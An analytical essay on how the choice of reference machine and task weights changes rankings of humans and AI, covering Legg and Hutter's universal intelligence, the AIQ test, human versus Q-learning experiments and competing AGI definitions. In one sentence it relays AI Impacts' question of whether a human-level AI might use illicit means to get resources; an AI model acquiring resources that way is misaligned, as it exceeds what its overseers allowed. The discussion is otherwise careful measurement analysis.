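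*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also fixes one reference computer, but connects it to an "oracle" that stores all the information an observer already has. The length of a description then depends on what is in the store. A program that produces the text of *Hamlet* needs the whole play if the store is empty, but only a short command if the store includes a copy. If an observer knows of a better computer, the store can include an interpreter for it, so the original choice of computer matters little. The paper proves that an ideal predictor with this store can do substantially worse than a rival only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data.

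This works well for prediction, where one observer has one store of information, but a ranking of two agents may involve two stores. A store of sonar recordings could make pool navigation simple, and a library could do the same for written puzzles. The examiner would have to decide whose information to use, and that choice could determine whether the dolphin or the human comes first. The paper's guarantee covers errors in prediction, not the effect of this choice on the ranking.

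Even so, agreeing on a machine would have practical benefits. Two laboratories that used the same machine and the same approximations could check each other's results, and if they chose the machine in advance, nobody could pick one to suit a favourite agent. Practical tests already do something similar by using one very simple machine.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the order of a human and an AI. So if everyone who uses an agreed machine reports that the human comes first, their agreement is no evidence that the human is more intelligent. Many other measurements depend on conventions without this problem. For example, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings but not which of two days was warmer.

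## What happened when tests built on the measure were run?

Nobody can compute Υ, so a practical test has to approximate both the infinite sum over environments and the complexities that set their weights. Legg and Veness did this by random sampling in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates each program by picking symbols at random until it picks an end-of-program symbol. It then runs each program as an environment and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so a plain average already gives them more weight.

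Sampling also saves a lot of computation. The C-test, a 1998 test made of letter sequences, required computing the complexity of each item, and finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

### A reference machine with eight symbols

Legg and Veness chose BF, a minimal programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight one-character commands move a pointer along a tape, add or subtract 1, read, write, and mark the start and end of a loop. The program reads the agent's actions from an input tape. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation. For example, the program ",.." reads an action and writes it out twice, once as the reward and once as the observation, so an agent does best by always choosing the highest-numbered action.

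Legg and Veness added a command that produces a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also ran every program twice, the second time with the sign of each reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0.

Legg and Veness discarded some programs because they took more than 1,000 steps to respond (about 10 per cent did) and others because they lacked a command to read or to write. Dropping programs that never read anything can't change how two agents rank, because such a program gives every agent the same average reward. Dropping slow programs could change the ranking, but Legg and Veness saw no measurable effect when they raised the time limit.

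They tested six agents. The simplest agent acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Q(0) is a form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its learning rate automatically. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures. They ran every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time, on 10,000 sampled programs.

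With 100,000 rounds per program, the scores rose in exactly this order, with the random agent at 0 and MC-AIXI highest. Legg and Veness show the scores in between only in a graph. MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently when it ran more simulations before each move.

With fewer rounds, all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI was no longer at the top, because its model takes a long time to learn. An examiner can therefore change the ranking by changing the length of the test, without changing the weights on environments.

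### One data point

Legg and Veness then varied the machine. They used tapes with 2, 10 and 20 possible symbols instead of 5, made the observations longer, and swapped the order of reward and observation. Tapes with more symbols slowed every agent's learning, but the results were otherwise much the same.

They knew about Hibbard's rigged machines but had expected a fairly simple, natural machine to give sensible results. They admit that BF is only "one data point" for this, but are encouraged that it was the first and only reference machine they tried. That is a fair point, since it means they didn't search for a machine that gave the order they wanted.

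It is much weaker evidence that the choice of machine matters little, because all the variants are dialects of BF. Legg and Veness did not test a machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, or one like Prolog, which is built around logical rules. They expected the first to favour agents that handle lists well and the second to favour agents that handle logical rules well.

Legg and Veness's choice of agents also made the ranking unusually unlikely to change with the weighting. Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case, and they searched for each agent's best settings before comparing them. As long as that search includes λ = 0, Q(λ) should never score below Q(0) on any machine, apart from sampling error. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, like the dolphin and the human, using two unrelated languages.

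Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the AIQ experiments. The results agreed well with the originals for Freq and the three Q-learning agents but differed for MC-AIXI. Changing the range of observations made no qualitative difference, as Legg and Veness had found in 2011. Changing the range of actions had some effect, contrary to their finding. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings. The differences between agents were also small, so the environments may not be complex enough.

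Even so, his survey from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, called AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical intelligence test of artificial systems. Work on the test continued until at least 2023, when *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* extended it to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward.

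### A test that adapts to whoever takes it

AIQ gives every agent the same mixture of environments for the same number of rounds. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted an "anytime test" that would work for agents of any speed or intelligence and give a score whenever the examiner stopped it.

The test uses only environments that are reward-sensitive and balanced. In a reward-sensitive environment, the agent can always influence its reward within a set number of actions, whatever has happened so far. In a balanced environment, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random gets an average reward of 0.

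Reward sensitivity rules out the trap that pushes AIXI's score to nearly 0, in which the first move fixes all later rewards. But a slightly softer trap passes both conditions. Suppose one opening move lets the agent choose between rewards of 0.9 and 1 in every later round, and the other lets it choose between −0.9 and −1. A random agent averages 0, and every agent can always affect its rewards, but the opening move still determines almost all of the agent's score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggest letting a random agent play each environment for a while before the test starts. In this environment, chance would then decide which pair of rewards the tested agent could choose from.

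Their measure of complexity adds the program's length to the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond. If the logarithm is to base 2, a response time of 1,000 steps adds about ten bits. Unlike K, this measure can be computed if the number of rounds is limited. It also keeps very slow environments out of the early part of the test.

The test starts at complexity 1 and gives the agent one microsecond in the first environment. After each environment, the complexity changes in proportion to the average reward. At complexity 10, an average of 1 moves the agent up to 15 and an average of −1 moves it down to 5. The time allowed grows by half after each environment, whatever the result, and no environment comes up twice. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. An agent can't raise its score by failing on purpose to get back to easier environments, because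 it would collect negative rewards on the way.

Complexity now determines when an environment appears instead of giving it a fixed weight. The choice of reference machine still matters because it determines which environments belong to a given level, such as level 10. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect longer tests to depend less on this choice, but they don't prove it.

The time rule limits how well a person can score. The time allowed starts at one microsecond and first exceeds one second in the 36th environment, so a person who needs a second for each action earns 0 in the first 35. A 20-minute test has room for 49 complete environments, and even perfect play in the other 14 would give this person a score of only 0.29, while a fast program can earn rewards from the start. Starting the test at one second would remove this limit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count in this version,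 and they also describe one that counts actions instead of seconds. They recommend using both to tell a slow but intelligent agent from a dull one.

The score may also fail to separate weak agents from strong ones. The level rises after positive rewards and falls after negative ones, so an agent that stops succeeding at some level will hover around it, earning roughly as much as it loses. Over a long test, a weak agent hovering at level 5 and a strong one hovering at level 50 could both average close to 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that complex environments also contain simple patterns, so a capable agent should keep earning something at every level. They left open whether this holds for their measure of complexity.

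### Twenty people and a Q-learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, members of the same group, tested people and a Q-learning program on generated tasks. They didn't use the anytime procedure, so the difficulty did not adapt and time did not count. They recruited 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each person completed seven exercises, and the program then did the same seven.

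Each exercise took place on a small network of cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around it in fixed, repeating patterns, with Good leaving rewards and Evil leaving penalties. The player wasn't told which was which and had to work out where Good would go next. Over the course of the test, the networks grew from three cells to nine and the exercises from 20 moves to 80, for a total of 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes at the researchers' estimate of four seconds per move.

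The scale runs from −1 to 1, and random play averages 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the humans averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The published test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. So either could have a small lead, but a large human lead on these tasks is not plausible.

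Giving the seven exercises different weights would hardly have changed this. Both averages stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 for every size of network, so reweighting might have changed who came first, but only different kinds of environments could have put the humans far ahead.

### Choices besides the weights

The exercises also differed considerably from a sample drawn under a universal prior. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues fixed the seven network sizes in advance and generated the movements with simple random rules, rather than with a language that can express any program. They estimated complexity afterwards by compressing the movement patterns, much as a zip program would. Humans and Q-learning both did worse as complexity rose, but the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for humans (−0.26).

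Preparation differed too. To choose two settings for Q-learning, the researchers tried 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with episodes of 10,000 steps. If each session was one episode, the program had four billion steps of practice, compared with 350 moves for a person. But people could use what they learnt in one exercise in the next, while the program started each one afresh.

People saw the cells as coloured squares, with a green upward arrow for a reward and a red downward arrow for a penalty. The researchers chose neutral symbols for Good and Evil, avoiding a skull and crossbones, for instance. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), a later account of the project, explains that the researchers avoided an ordinary two-dimensional grid because it would favour humans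 and other animals with an inborn sense of direction, as well as programs with built-in geometry. It might also put blind people at a disadvantage.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that adult humans, blind people, dolphins and machines may each need a different interface for the same test. Testers must then choose what to use as a reward, which Υ doesn't specify because its formula treats a reward as a number. For apes, they suggest two pieces of fruit for a high reward, one for a middling reward and none for a low one. If an ape cares less about the second piece than a person does about a green arrow, it may try less hard and score lower, even if it understands the task just as well.

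### Why the humans didn't win

The researchers didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They mentioned the small sample and Q-learning's tuned settings, but mainly blamed the distribution of environments. A universal distribution favours very simple patterns and, in their view, leaves almost no room for rich interaction, so they called for environments that reward social skills and knowledge built up over time. The 2012 account adds that Good and Evil never reacted to the player and that the tasks were small enough for Q-learning to store in its table. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

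These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them, because the participants faced only one class of environments. The researchers were confident that humans are more intelligent, so they rejected a distribution under which humans didn't score higher. Legg and Veness likewise counted it in AIQ's favour that the agents finished in the expected order. Checking a test against an expected ranking is a reasonable way to catch a bad test. But if researchers adjust the environments until humans beat Q-learning, that result is no longer independent evidence that humans are more intelligent.

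Later work changed the environments. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo put Q-learning and two similar programs into competitive and cooperative settings to see how much the presence of other agents affects their scores. *Comparing humans and AI agents* had already suggested the name "universal psychometrics" for a discipline that might grow out of such experiments. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) described this discipline as covering subjects of any kind and reported arguments for basing universal tests on algorithmic information theory. Hernández-Orallo's later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describes AI systems by 14 separate abilities.

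## Can human-level AI be defined without choosing weights?

Suppose "human-level AI" means an AI whose universal intelligence score, Υ, is at least as high as a person's. For any two agents that behave differently, the choice of reference machine can determine which scores higher. A thermostat would therefore qualify on some machines, and the most capable AI in existence would fail on others. But few people who talk about human-level AI mean Υ, and perhaps another definition avoids the problem.

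### How low would humans score?

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are very far from generally intelligent. People solve many problems, but mostly when the problems come in a format that suits human learning. They would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine does. The post concludes that humans would probably "score very low" on the scale of intelligence behind AIXI.

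A commenter objects that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines, so evolution has produced about as good a general intelligence as one could reasonably expect. The post's author replies that, as far as they can tell, humans do not rank particularly high on any measure that isn't modelled on humans.

The objection is right about the long run, since no general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever stop. It is weaker for the short run, because anyone with the machine's rule table can follow it step by step, and a laptop can run a billion steps in the time a person with a pencil needs for a few. So people may do no worse than any other predictor on the hardest questions about such machines and still do much worse than a laptop on the easier ones.

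On an ordinary reference machine, the score depends mostly on simple environments, because they carry most of the weight, and not on complicated ones, as both sides assume. Whether people score low therefore also depends on the weights. The human in the three-agent example can score anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9.

Anyone defining "human-level" has to either use a weighting over all computable environments, which doesn't favor the things people do, or choose a weighting with people in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect any attempt at an unbiased weighting to be hopeless, or else to produce many very different composites that are equally plausible.

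### Keeping to human tasks

One response is to accept the second half of the dilemma and count only tasks within the human range. François Chollet, then at Google, did this openly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he sought a measure of "human-like general intelligence". His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), relies on an explicit list of background knowledge that he chose to be as close as possible to what people are born with, so that humans and AI systems can be compared fairly.

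Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than as skill itself, because a developer can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learnt it using an ability that also works for other tasks. A chess program may have no such ability. On this view, strong chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a program.

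The restriction excludes the dolphin's pool and the random Turing machines, but the remaining tasks, such as written puzzles and code search, still need weights. Measuring efficiency also requires choosing how much built-in knowledge should count as equal to, say, a thousand hours of practice. Chollet's formal definition still depends on a reference machine, because he bases it on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program lengths.

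The weights could instead come from the market. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a job if it does the job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann uses the term "transformative AI" for the point at which AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

No examiner has to invent these weights, but they have odd effects. In an economy of 60 carers who earn £25,000 each and 20 software engineers who earn £100,000 each, an AI that can replace only the engineers covers a quarter of the workers but 57 per cent of the wages, so it passes. If competition from the AI then halves the engineers' pay, they account for only 40 per cent of the wages, and the same AI no longer passes. Looking after one's own children is unpaid, so it has no weight.

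AI companies' definitions often use the word "most" instead of specifying weights. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google refers to matching them at "most cognitive tasks". But nobody can tell whether an AI meets such a definition without deciding how to divide up the work or tasks and how much each part counts.

### Better at everything

A definition that requires AI to outperform humans at every task, rather than most tasks, needs no weights. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the definition of "high-level machine intelligence" that two surveys of AI experts used in 2016 and 2022: unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The experts had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless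 of whether anyone had adopted them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) similarly defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These are dominance definitions, so an AI that meets one comes out ahead however the items on the list are weighted.

The drawback is that a single item can decide the result. An AI that meets the standard in 499 of 500 listed occupations fails, just like an AI that meets it in none. AI Impacts gives an example in which the missing item hardly matters. A small group of customers might always prefer human waiters, which would make little difference to the economy but would keep AI from competing fully for that job. The last item still has to count, because an examiner could put nearly all the weight on it.

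Choosing which occupations to list also involves choosing weights. Leaving out physical occupations gives them a weight of zero. Splitting one occupation into ten specialities replaces one standard with ten, so a finer list is harder to pass. A coarser list still requires weights for the tasks within each occupation. Lawyers research, draft, negotiate and advise, and whether an AI that does two of these very well and two badly is better than a 90th-percentile lawyer depends on how much each task counts.

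"Better and more cheaply" also involves comparing both quality and price. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces all hairdressers by offering haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. Such an AI doesn't meet the definition. Anyone who still wants to count it has to choose a weight that sets how much lost quality a lower price can make up for.

Some people leave cost out of the definition of human-level AI and would apply the term even to an AI that cost ten billion dollars a year to run. AI Impacts considers this definition useful for asking how people will respond to such an AI, or whether it might use illicit means to get resources. For questions about jobs and economic growth, it considers the definition that requires human prices useful.

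### Which human?

The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is human-level in each occupation, but an AI that met it in every office job would be far beyond any individual, because no person is better than 90 per cent of the professionals in all of those jobs. AI Impacts makes the same point about its own term, saying that the first machine at least as good as a human at every skill will in practice be much better at many of them.

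Fletcher and Khan point out that the usual definitions leave open whether the comparison is with the best human at each task, a randomly selected one or an average. Some discussions seem to have several people or even all of humanity in mind. The choice can change the result. Suppose three people and an AI take two tests, with these invented scores:

| | Drafting contracts | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|
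| Ann | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The AI beats Cal at both tasks. It equals the average of the three people at contracts and exceeds it at tutoring, but it falls short of the best person at each task. It beats Ann overall only if contracts get less than half the weight. So whether the same scores count as human-level depends on the standard, and if the standard is a randomly chosen person, it also depends on who is chosen.

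People can also mistake a claim about one occupation for a claim about intelligence in general. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compared the coding ability of its model Claude with that of the company's top engineers when she suggested that some models had already reached a kind of AGI. That is a very high human standard, but only for coding.

### Giving up the single scale

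The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel would stop ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they do not combine the results into one score. They argue that if one model gives a system a general intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

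In the second model, the ranking can change even if the weights stay the same, because it also depends on how the scores are combined. The 2014 LessWrong post describes hypothetical AIs with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and compares (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). It multiplies the three scores to get an AI's power, which gives 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized AI ranks highest. Adding the scores gives the same order. But if an AI is only as strong as its weakest ability, the AI with three equal scores ranks highest and the other two tie.

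Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between "familiar" intelligence, which resembles ours, and "strange" intelligence, which combines strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar patterns. They expect AI to stay strange. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but this doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has the wide abilities that may accompany such a score in humans.

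This is a sound warning against judging a system by one task, but it doesn't show that overall comparisons are always arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make one themselves when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That ranking holds because nearly all the plausible ways of measuring narrowness agree on it.

Judging how "familiar" an intelligence is also requires weights, because a system can resemble us closely in some respects and not at all in others. These respects include reasoning methods, speed, learnt habits and outward behaviour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask who "we" are. A hunter-gatherer's intelligence will be less familiar than a neighbour's to most people in a rich industrial country.

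A single number loses less information when abilities are more closely correlated. If those who do better on one task nearly always do better on the others, changing the weights will rarely change the ranking. Human test results correlate, and psychologists call the common factor g. But AI abilities need not correlate in the same way, a point made in the LessWrong post.

### Giving up generality

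Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that generality is the wrong goal. The group includes Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that humans have general intelligence. They think evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world and that we don't notice our blind spots. They illustrate this with Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. In their view, he looks good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult to write.

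Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The share of problems people can handle also depends on the weighting. It is tiny if every possible problem counts equally. For example, a rule that turns 100 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer can be written as a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰. Most such rules have no description shorter than their table, so no brain or computer can store more than a tiny fraction of them. But under a universal prior on an ordinary machine, rules with short descriptions have most of the weight, and people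 can cope with many of those.

Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". They appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem and argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none left for each of infinitely many tasks. The theorem assumes that all tasks have equal weight, and the energy argument assumes that the system divides its energy equally among them. Υ weights environments unequally, so an agent can put its effort into the few that carry the most weight. No real system can reach the maximum score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches its maximum.

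Their own goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. The measure is how fast it acquires new skills.

The first part of the definition again uses dominance, this time applied to learning. The second part depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and call the choice "largely orthogonal" to their argument, but it is central to a ranking. If one system learns to predict how proteins fold in a day and to do laundry in a month, and another does the reverse, which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets.

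Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, but they accept systems made up of specialists. A company could put both AIs behind one interface, and whether it had built two narrow systems or a general one would then be a matter of definition.

### Writing the tasks into the definition

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the weights part of the definition. The paper treats "this system is an AGI" as incomplete, like "this town is to the north", until one specifies a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and limits on computing time, memory and other resources. Relative to these choices, an agent is an AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for instance, requires it to reach a fixed standard on a random task with a high probability, such as 90 per cent. Others require that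 earlier tasks help with new ones, that small changes to a task rarely harm performance much and that the agent can judge its own chances of success.

Recent announcements show why this might help. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Majumdar would call such claims undefined rather than false.

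Majumdar's basic point, that the result can change with the task probabilities, is correct and needs little proof. Majumdar also states several stronger theorems, but the proofs do not fully support most of them.

An agent whose failure rate is below the limit set by the breadth axiom keeps its AGI status under small enough changes in the task probabilities. If the limit is 10 per cent and the agent fails on 2 per cent of tasks, moving less than 8 per cent of the probability can't push it over. According to the fragility theorem, however, arbitrarily small changes can cost an agent its AGI status if it fails any task. The proof doesn't establish this, because it has to move more probability onto the failed task than the axiom's limit, which in this example means more than 10 per cent.

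The theorem on robustness wrongly states that an agent fails the robustness axiom if some permitted change to the tasks has any chance of doing it serious harm. The last step of the proof requires 1 ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the axiom allows, and this is true only if δ is zero. For example, if the change does serious harm in 1 per cent of tasks and the axiom allows 5 per cent, the agent passes.

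Another result limits the average gap between an agent's score on the n tasks it learnt from and its expected score on new ones. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where I is how much information the agent has absorbed about the training tasks. A small I therefore makes the gap small. With I = 2 and n = 400, for example, it is at most 0.1. This counts against Majumdar's inference that when I is small, observed gains can't reliably establish that the agent will do well on new tasks.

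Majumdar then argues that no program can certify AGI, either in another system or in itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem holds because programs may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the tasks are finite in number and each has a time limit, an examiner with enough computing power can run the agent on all of them. If there are infinitely many, a finite number still carries almost all the probability, so the examiner can estimate the pass rate closely enough to classify any agent that isn't exactly on the threshold.

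The most useful theorem for defining human-level AI shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get under any set of probabilities is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no definition based on average performance can be independent of the probabilities. But the theorem provides one, because an agent meets a standard under every weighting exactly when it meets that standard on every task. This is the dominance approach with a fixed standard in place of a human rival. It is very demanding but well defined. Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" if they name no tasks or means of evaluation. That criticism doesn't apply to the surveys that asked experts about "every task".

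### Clear cases without exact thresholds

In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say they think this much precision is unnecessary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument. They agree that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.

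Chen and colleagues require general intelligence to have enough breadth and depth, according to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*. A child, an ordinary adult and Einstein all have general intelligence to different degrees. None of them can move eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but this doesn't count against their general intelligence. A university summary by Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the leading language models have already reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

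This is a good answer to vagueness, but weights raise a different problem, because changing them can change which of two systems ranks higher. With a vague word like "tall", people may disagree about whether someone of 178 centimetres is tall, but they will agree on which of two people is taller.

The argument can still be adapted, because a comparison is clear if all reasonable weightings agree on it, and establishing that often doesn't require exact weights. In the three-agent example, the human beats the dolphin whenever pool navigation has at most 36 per cent of the weight, however the rest is divided between puzzles and code. People who disagree about nearly everything else could accept that limit. Comparing the human with the coding program is harder. The human leads by 0.1 in the pool and in the puzzles but trails by 0.4 in code search, so the program ranks higher if code search has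 more than 20 per cent of the weight. Reasonable people could choose a weight above or below that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also says, in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*, that differences between definitions of AGI didn't matter much while it was still very far away, but that the details become relevant as we get closer. An AI that trails people at every task ranks below them under any weighting, but once it leads at some tasks and trails at others, its rank can depend on how the definition weights them.

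Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous noted places where Chen and colleagues seem to choose a weighting without saying so. Chen and colleagues start with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story points out that they later dismiss the demand for physical abilities as anthropocentric, although their own definition refers to humans. In terms of weights, tasks that require a body are counted in the definition but given zero weight when a critic raises them.

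Kenny Easwaran identifies the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has it, as too remote from most discussion of AI. This is a fair way to settle how to use a word, but it means they admit only weightings under which people do well, so they assume the high human score rather than discover it.

Tim Maudlin argues that a large enough look-up table could give every right answer without being at all intelligent, so he wants to know how a system arrives at its answers as well as how good they are. No choice of weights could meet this objection, because for Maudlin even a perfect score on every task would not settle whether the system is intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept such a table as intelligent.

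## How much do weights change current scores of AI against humans?

Current benchmarks each use a finite list of tasks instead of averaging over every computable environment, so nobody has to pick a reference machine. But anyone who combines the results into one score still has to decide how much each task counts, and weighting them equally is one such decision.

The short list is an improvement because some rankings on a finite list hold under every weighting. For example, once the examiner left out the pool, the dolphin came last under every weighting.

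### A test for any table of scores

For two systems, A and B, A's lead over B in each row is negative where B is ahead. A's overall lead, L, is the weighted average of these row leads. If no row lead is negative and at least one is positive, no weighting can put B ahead, although the two tie if all the weight is on rows where they are level. If any row lead is negative, putting nearly all the weight on that row puts B ahead.

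We can also compute how large a shift this takes. Moving a share t of the total weight from one row to another reduces L by t times the difference between the two row leads. The smallest shift that reverses the order therefore takes weight from A's best row and gives it to A's worst. The two systems tie when

t = L / (d_best − d_worst),

where d_best and d_worst are A's leads in those two rows. If A's best row has less weight than t, the shift uses it up and continues with the next best row.

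In the three-agent example, the coding program leads the human by 0.067 with equal weights. Its lead is 0.4 in code search and −0.1 in each of the other two tasks, so t, the smallest share of the total weight that must move to produce a tie, is 0.067 / 0.5, or about 13 per cent. Moving that share from code search to puzzles lowers the weight on code search from 33 per cent to 20 per cent, and the program and the human then tie.

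The units in each row also matter. If the examiner marks code search out of 0.5 instead of 1, the program gets 0.45 and the human 0.25, and with equal weights the two tie overall. Halving a row's scale has the same effect on the ranking as halving its weight, so even with equal weights, rows whose scores are more spread out can have more influence on the total. Rescaling a row never changes who leads in it, which is another reason to check the rows before the total.

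### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set out a table of this kind for AI and people. They define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Here are their scores, rescaled so that 100 is the human standard in every row:

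| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
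| Speed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 27 | 57 | 30 |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities and ties in the other three, so no weighting puts GPT-4 ahead. Splitting the ten into the 47 narrower abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list doesn't change this, because GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all of them.

The speed row might change under finer measurement, because its scores are whole points out of ten and Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. If a finer test put GPT-4 ahead by 20 in speed, only extreme weightings would favour GPT-4. The smallest shift that produces a tie moves to speed all the weight from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing and half the weight from reading and writing, which gives speed 45 per cent of the total.

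GPT-5's own total is much less stable than its lead over GPT-4:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics only | 60 | 97 |
| The three kinds of memory and speed only | 23 | 28 |
| Half on long-term memory storage, the rest shared equally | 15 | 32 |

These weightings are deliberately lopsided. But even if every ability must keep between 5 and 15 per cent of the weight, GPT-5's total can be anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5. GPT-4's highest total under the same limits is 38.5, so GPT-5 stays ahead even when its least favourable weighting is compared with GPT-4's most favourable. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is therefore a solid result, but the claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI mostly reflects the choice to divide the score into ten equal parts.

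Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and warn that the total could mislead, since an AI that scored 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

Their project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table doesn't show how the models of late 2026 compare with people. Some of its zeros may also be out of date.

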